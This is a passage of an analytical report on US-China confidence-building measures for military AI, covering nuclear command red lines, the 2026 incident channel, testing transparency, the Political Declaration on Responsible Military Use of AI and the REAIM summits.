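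AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals that two participants published in September 2026, shortly before Xi was due in Washington. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments could not use the phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy.

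These proposals fill gaps in the 2024 statement. Jiang's definition clarifies its vaguest word. The red line against attacking command systems may matter more, because such an attack could make a government fear it was about to lose its ability to retaliate. If Horowitz's theory is correct, protecting these systems would weaken the case for a dead hand, while a promise about launch decisions alone would not.

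The experts cannot commit either government to their proposals. The dialogue's work helps to inform official discussions, according to AsiaOne, but neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September. Choosing what to work on is also difficult. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, cites Sisson's observation that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely any particular AI-powered military crisis is. Xiao adds that confidence-building measures require the two countries to get beyond the security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself look threatening to the other. This requirement is nearly circular, since such measures are meant to reduce that kind of suspicion.

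### The 2026 summit and the incident channel

Official talks resumed under Donald Trump. When he visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between the two governments. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations.

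Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit on September 25 without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), which the Institute for Security and Technology published that day. Late that night, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The White House also announced an agreement to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed both plans the next day but used the term "AI" throughout, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

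The Chinese account of the summit also included the statement that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan sees a similarity to the 2024 statement. The new wording is much broader but commits Beijing to less, because it doesn't specify a weapon or a decision.

The channel was still mostly a plan that autumn. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the announcement did not specify which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, the November talks had still not taken place a week later, and public statements did not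 specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Three days after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said Beijing wanted to continue the exchanges but saw the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The two governments could still warn each other about accidents despite this disagreement.

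A more serious doubt is whether anyone would answer a hotline in time. Jiang wanted a military hotline because one country's automated cyber defences might trigger the other's before a human could step in. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University noted in January 2026 that Chinese officials had refused American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A hotline that slow could help two governments sort out an accident afterwards, but it could not stop an exchange that lasts minutes.

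On November 6, Lonergan argued that the dialogue and the channel should be judged as confidence-building measures. They are not arms control, because they would not slow either country's work on AI or change the balance between them, and they include no verification. She thinks they could still reduce tension and the risk of accidental escalation, but she doubts that the Cold War record fully applies, since both the rivalry and the technology are different.

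Lonergan's case rests on the mixed motives of the US and Chinese governments, which both want to win at AI but worry about what it might do to decisions on nuclear weapons. As early as 2021, a Chinese position paper warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. Lonergan adds that Beijing views AI's dangers as a matter of regime and party security. That could make the channel harder to use, because the Communist Party may be slowest to report an incident that suggests it has lost control.

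The choice of officials also matters. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons, while in Washington several agencies share responsibility for it. But the Treasury and China's trade negotiators did the preparatory work for the new channel. If they also run it, the officials who know most about nuclear launch may not take part.

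## Shared norms, testing standards and the Political Declaration

Incident rules and hotlines help once something has gone wrong. In their 2021 report, Horowitz and Scharre also proposed ways to make accidents rarer by changing how each country builds, tests and uses military AI. Their proposals include published principles, a code of conduct, and more openness about test and evaluation (T&E), the procedures a military uses to check that a system works as intended before and after fielding it.

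### Principles and a code of conduct

In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In the CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre treat these as an early case of a government promoting norms. Such a document may persuade other governments that senior officials have thought about the risks. At home, an official who wants more testing can cite it against colleagues who want to move faster. The effect at home is probably more dependable, since it doesn't require a rival's trust. But a government that promotes AI ethics while using AI for internal repression damages its credibility, and perhaps the norm too if other states don't object.

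A code of conduct would be a written set of rules or principles that several governments share, and it would not have to be legally binding. Horowitz and Scharre wanted the major military powers to join, but thought a statement by like-minded countries would still have some value. They worried that a vague code might reduce interest in more specific agreements, and that disputes over details could lead governments to start rival forums, as arguably happened with cyber. A country that held back a weapon because it trusted the code would also be vulnerable if its adversary cheated, so they expected governments to prefer a loose code that doesn't limit anyone's capabilities.

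### Openness about testing

The T&E proposals respond to the risk that governments will cut testing short for fear that a rival will field a system first. Horowitz and Scharre call this a "race to the bottom" on safety and suggested four ways to slow it:

- National leaders could stress T&E in public, preferably while spending more on it.
- Governments could publish their T&E procedures without revealing what a system can do. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, which it urges on other countries without releasing its own reviews of particular weapons.
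- States could agree on common standards for good T&E, building on civilian ones, though nobody could enforce or verify them.
- Civilian scientists from rival countries could work together on AI safety, much as Americans and Soviets cooperated on the Apollo-Soyuz space mission of 1975.

Published procedures may not slow an arms race. A rival that learns how many reviews an American weapon must pass may conclude that it has time to test its own, but it may also see a chance to field one first. The measure works better with a government that fears falling behind than with one that hopes to get ahead.

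### Helping a rival build better weapons

A bigger difficulty is that a country that learns to test its AI properly will have fewer accidents but also weapons that work better in a war. Horowitz and Scharre raise this problem for open procedures, common standards and civilian research. They don't resolve it, and conclude that a government would have to weigh the danger of a rival having unsafe systems against the danger of the rival having effective ones.

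The balance depends on how the systems fail. A drone that loses its way in wartime and hits nothing helps the enemy, while one that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship in peacetime may start a war that neither side wants. Better testing would tend to correct both faults. Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, linked safety to effectiveness in *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank: "A weapon system that isn't safe, that isn't predictable, doesn't work."

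Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that officials put the chance of a deliberate war with a rival at 5% over a decade, and the chance of an accidental one at 2%. Helping the rival test its weapons would halve the accidental risk, so the total would fall from 7% to 6%. But any war that did happen would be worse, because the rival's weapons would work better. Helping reduces the expected harm only if it makes a war less than about 17% worse. If the chance of deliberate war is 20%, that limit drops to about 5%. A government that expects to be attacked therefore has good reason not to share its testing methods, even if it also fears accidents.

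Horowitz and Scharre's partial answer is to share high-level information about procedures and withhold technical detail. A government might reveal that senior officials review a weapon before development and again before fielding, but not the test data or the methods that keep its software working under jamming. This would most help a rival with good engineers and impatient leaders, which needs a reason to wait more than it needs technical help. It would do little for a military that doesn't know how to test well, because the withheld knowledge that would help it prevent accidents would also improve its weapons.

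### What the Political Declaration contains

The nearest official counterpart to the proposed code of conduct is the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nextgov's *State Department Proposes International Principles for Responsible Military AI* (2023) reported that the State Department unveiled it in The Hague on February 16, 2023. The unveiling took place at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began. The original text listed 12 practices, including rigorous testing, steps to minimise unintended bias, auditable methods, and the use of AI in line with international law.

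The revised text of November 2023 merged these into 10 measures, dropped the provision on nuclear weapons and added material on automation bias. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, went through it line by line. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had helped to develop it. The measures apply to payroll and recruitment software as well as to weapons. Several are quite concrete:

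- Senior officials should oversee systems whose failure could have grave consequences. Pentagon rules already require this for most autonomous weapons, before development and again before fielding.
- States should minimise "unintended" bias. The qualifier leaves room for deliberate preferences, such as a promotion tool that favours officers with language skills.
- People who use a system, or approve its use, should have enough training to know its limits and resist automation bias.
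- Testing should continue throughout a system's life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, its owners should check that critical safety features still work.
- States should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Steene and Jenks compare this to the automatic self-destruct on a space rocket, which reacts faster than a human controller.

The Declaration calls for less openness than Horowitz and Scharre had proposed. Methods, data and documentation should be transparent only to a state's own defence personnel, and Steene and Jenks stress that outsiders need not be able to audit them. Endorsing states also promise to "release appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but each decides what is appropriate. The Declaration thus endorses rigorous testing without setting a common standard for it. Since states would disclose so little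 under it, it largely avoids the dilemma about improving a rival's weapons.

### Endorsements and follow-up

The United States announced no endorsements of the Political Declaration for more than eight months, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey for the American Society of International Law. On November 1, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first 31 countries. Steene and Jenks give 32, presumably counting the United States. The total reached 47 by the middle of that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), and Horowitz put it at 51 on January 9, 2024. By November 27, 2024, it was about 58. Most of these governments had joined within about ten weeks of Harris's announcement.

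China and Russia did not join the Political Declaration. Horowitz said in January 2024 that he hoped every country would, since nobody wants systems that behave unpredictably. China and Russia share that interest, but it doesn't give them a reason to sign an American text, because they can test their systems without it.

The endorsing states held their first plenary on March 19 and 20, 2024. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), 161 participants from 60 countries attended, and 54 states had endorsed the Political Declaration by then. The states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. The process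 is not publicly known to have produced a testing standard.

### Whether it builds confidence

In January 2024 Kahn called the Declaration the most comprehensive multilateral CBM for military AI that states had adopted. She argued that it could clarify intentions and, above all, encourage governments to field reliable systems. She also valued its scope, since it covered every military use of AI and had endorsers as different as Singapore and Malawi. United Nations talks had concentrated on lethal autonomous weapons, a small part of military AI. Cold War CBMs, in her account, worked because each dealt with a narrow part of the same problem and they reinforced one another. She argued that the Declaration would also need other CBMs alongside it, and some way of measuring progress.

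The Declaration provides a little transparency but no notification or monitoring, so it meets Horowitz and Scharre's definition of a CBM only under the loose use of the term that Desjardins warned against. Kahn's Cold War examples gave a rival something it could use, such as a telephone line or advance notice of troop movements, but the Declaration offers Chinese commanders nothing comparable. It may still reduce the risk of inadvertent war indirectly, because an accident by an American ally could pull the United States into a crisis. Japan, for instance, endorsed the text, and safer Japanese drones would benefit China too.

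Critics attacked the Declaration from opposite directions. Campaigners for a treaty thought it far too weak. An official of Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", and the Arms Control Association also criticized it in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for the Defense of Democracies, quoted in The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, praised the effort but described the endorsers as a "hodgepodge of nations" that lacked the countries whose military AI he thought most worrying. His objection is the stronger argument against calling the Declaration a CBM, because a voluntary text can build confidence, as the Helsinki measures did, but only if rivals take part.

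### Who shaped the text

Horowitz worked in the Pentagon from April 2022 until 2024. Penn Global's *Rules of Engagement*, a profile from his own university, credits him with writing the Declaration while deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities. But he was probably still in an earlier job when the Declaration appeared in February 2023. At the CSIS event in January 2024, the host introduced the deputy assistant secretary post as new, and Horowitz explained that he had arrived to work on emerging capabilities policy before the department merged that office with the one for force development. This doesn't disprove his authorship, but it makes the profile weaker evidence for it.

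Kahn also worked in the same office, but apparently only later. Her January 2024 author biography lists the Council on Foreign Relations and Georgetown University but no government post.

In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, Perry World House's report on an October 2025 conference, Henry and Shattuck cite the Declaration as evidence of the centre's impact. They write that it emerged from conversations in the centre's research on emerging technologies, but they don't identify the conversations or any passage that came out of them. Officials have described the drafting as a shared effort. Horowitz himself called it a collaboration throughout the US government, and Steene and Jenks credit a number of people at the Defense and State Departments, along with allies.

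Much of the declaration's content also predates the research. The measure on bias closely follows the "equitable" principle that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, before the *Orbis* article appeared. The measure on senior oversight matches Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, although Horowitz helped revise that directive in January 2023, so by then some of the Pentagon's source material was partly his. In December 2021, four months before Horowitz joined the government, American diplomats had already recommended a voluntary international text, in the form of a non-binding code of conduct, at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

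Horowitz was one of several officials who turned existing Pentagon rules into an international text, and he had argued in print for similar steps. He may well have drafted much of it. But the US government would probably have produced something similar without Perry World House, since it already had the principles, the directive and a stated preference for voluntary rules. The research may have had more influence on the decision to promote the Pentagon's rules abroad. Kahn thought the United States had earlier missed an opportunity by not urging other countries to adopt them.

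### The American retreat and the 2026 summit

Under Donald Trump, the United States turned against international rule-making on military AI. In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution on the subject over American and Russian opposition (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States had supported the resolution's predecessor. Explaining its vote, it promised to reject any UN effort to assert control over AI. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy sets "any lawful use" as the only limit.

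The United States is not publicly known to have withdrawn its endorsement of the Declaration, but it no longer leads the process. In June 2026 Trump replaced Joe Biden's national security memorandum on AI, a separate domestic document that the White House described as outdated. The administration does accept some norms when it negotiates them directly with China. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

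Support for the REAIM summits fell as well.

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 on a later list | No | No |

China objected to the 2024 text mainly because it called for human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, 85 states attended the summit, but only 35 signed the declaration there. Delegates blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, added that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. The number of signatories had risen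 to 40 by late February, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, later listed 45.

In one of the more concrete passages, signatories encourage sharing information on national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security", which means sharing procedures but not secrets. This resembles the answer Horowitz and Scharre gave to their dilemma. The two countries whose accidents would be most dangerous declined to sign.

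*Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, which Horowitz and Kahn published soon after the summit, urged middle powers to carry on and not to worry much about whether Washington and Beijing took part. REAIM could take over some of the Declaration's work of helping countries learn to use military AI safely. This is sensible as a rescue plan, and it could matter in places such as South Asia, though Pakistan is on the Spanish list and India is not. But the 2020 argument relied heavily on the danger of war between great powers, which a programme for middle powers does little to address.

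### Narrower measures

The focus at the October 2025 Perry World House conference had already moved away from broad texts. Henry and Shattuck conclude that cooperation must be "narrow, concrete, and empirically testable" and should begin where interests overlap most, such as avoiding catastrophe and making systems reliable. Their emphasis differs from that of Kahn, who praised the Declaration largely for its breadth.

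The participants recommended common testing methods and shared categories for incidents, so that countries could learn from one another's near misses. They also proposed a peacetime promise not to attack AI infrastructure such as data centres. Allies would also run standing joint testing programmes, in which teams try to fool each other's systems with false signals or corrupted data. In pilot schemes, countries would standardise their test records so that officials in one country could understand another's evaluations.

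Those records would include datasets and testing tools, the sort of technical detail that Horowitz and Scharre advised governments to withhold from adversaries. Sharing such detail is no great problem among allies, but between the United States and China it would raise the full dilemma again. Shared incident categories are safer because they describe what went wrong without revealing how to build a working system. They would also help define the scope of the planned US-China incident channel.
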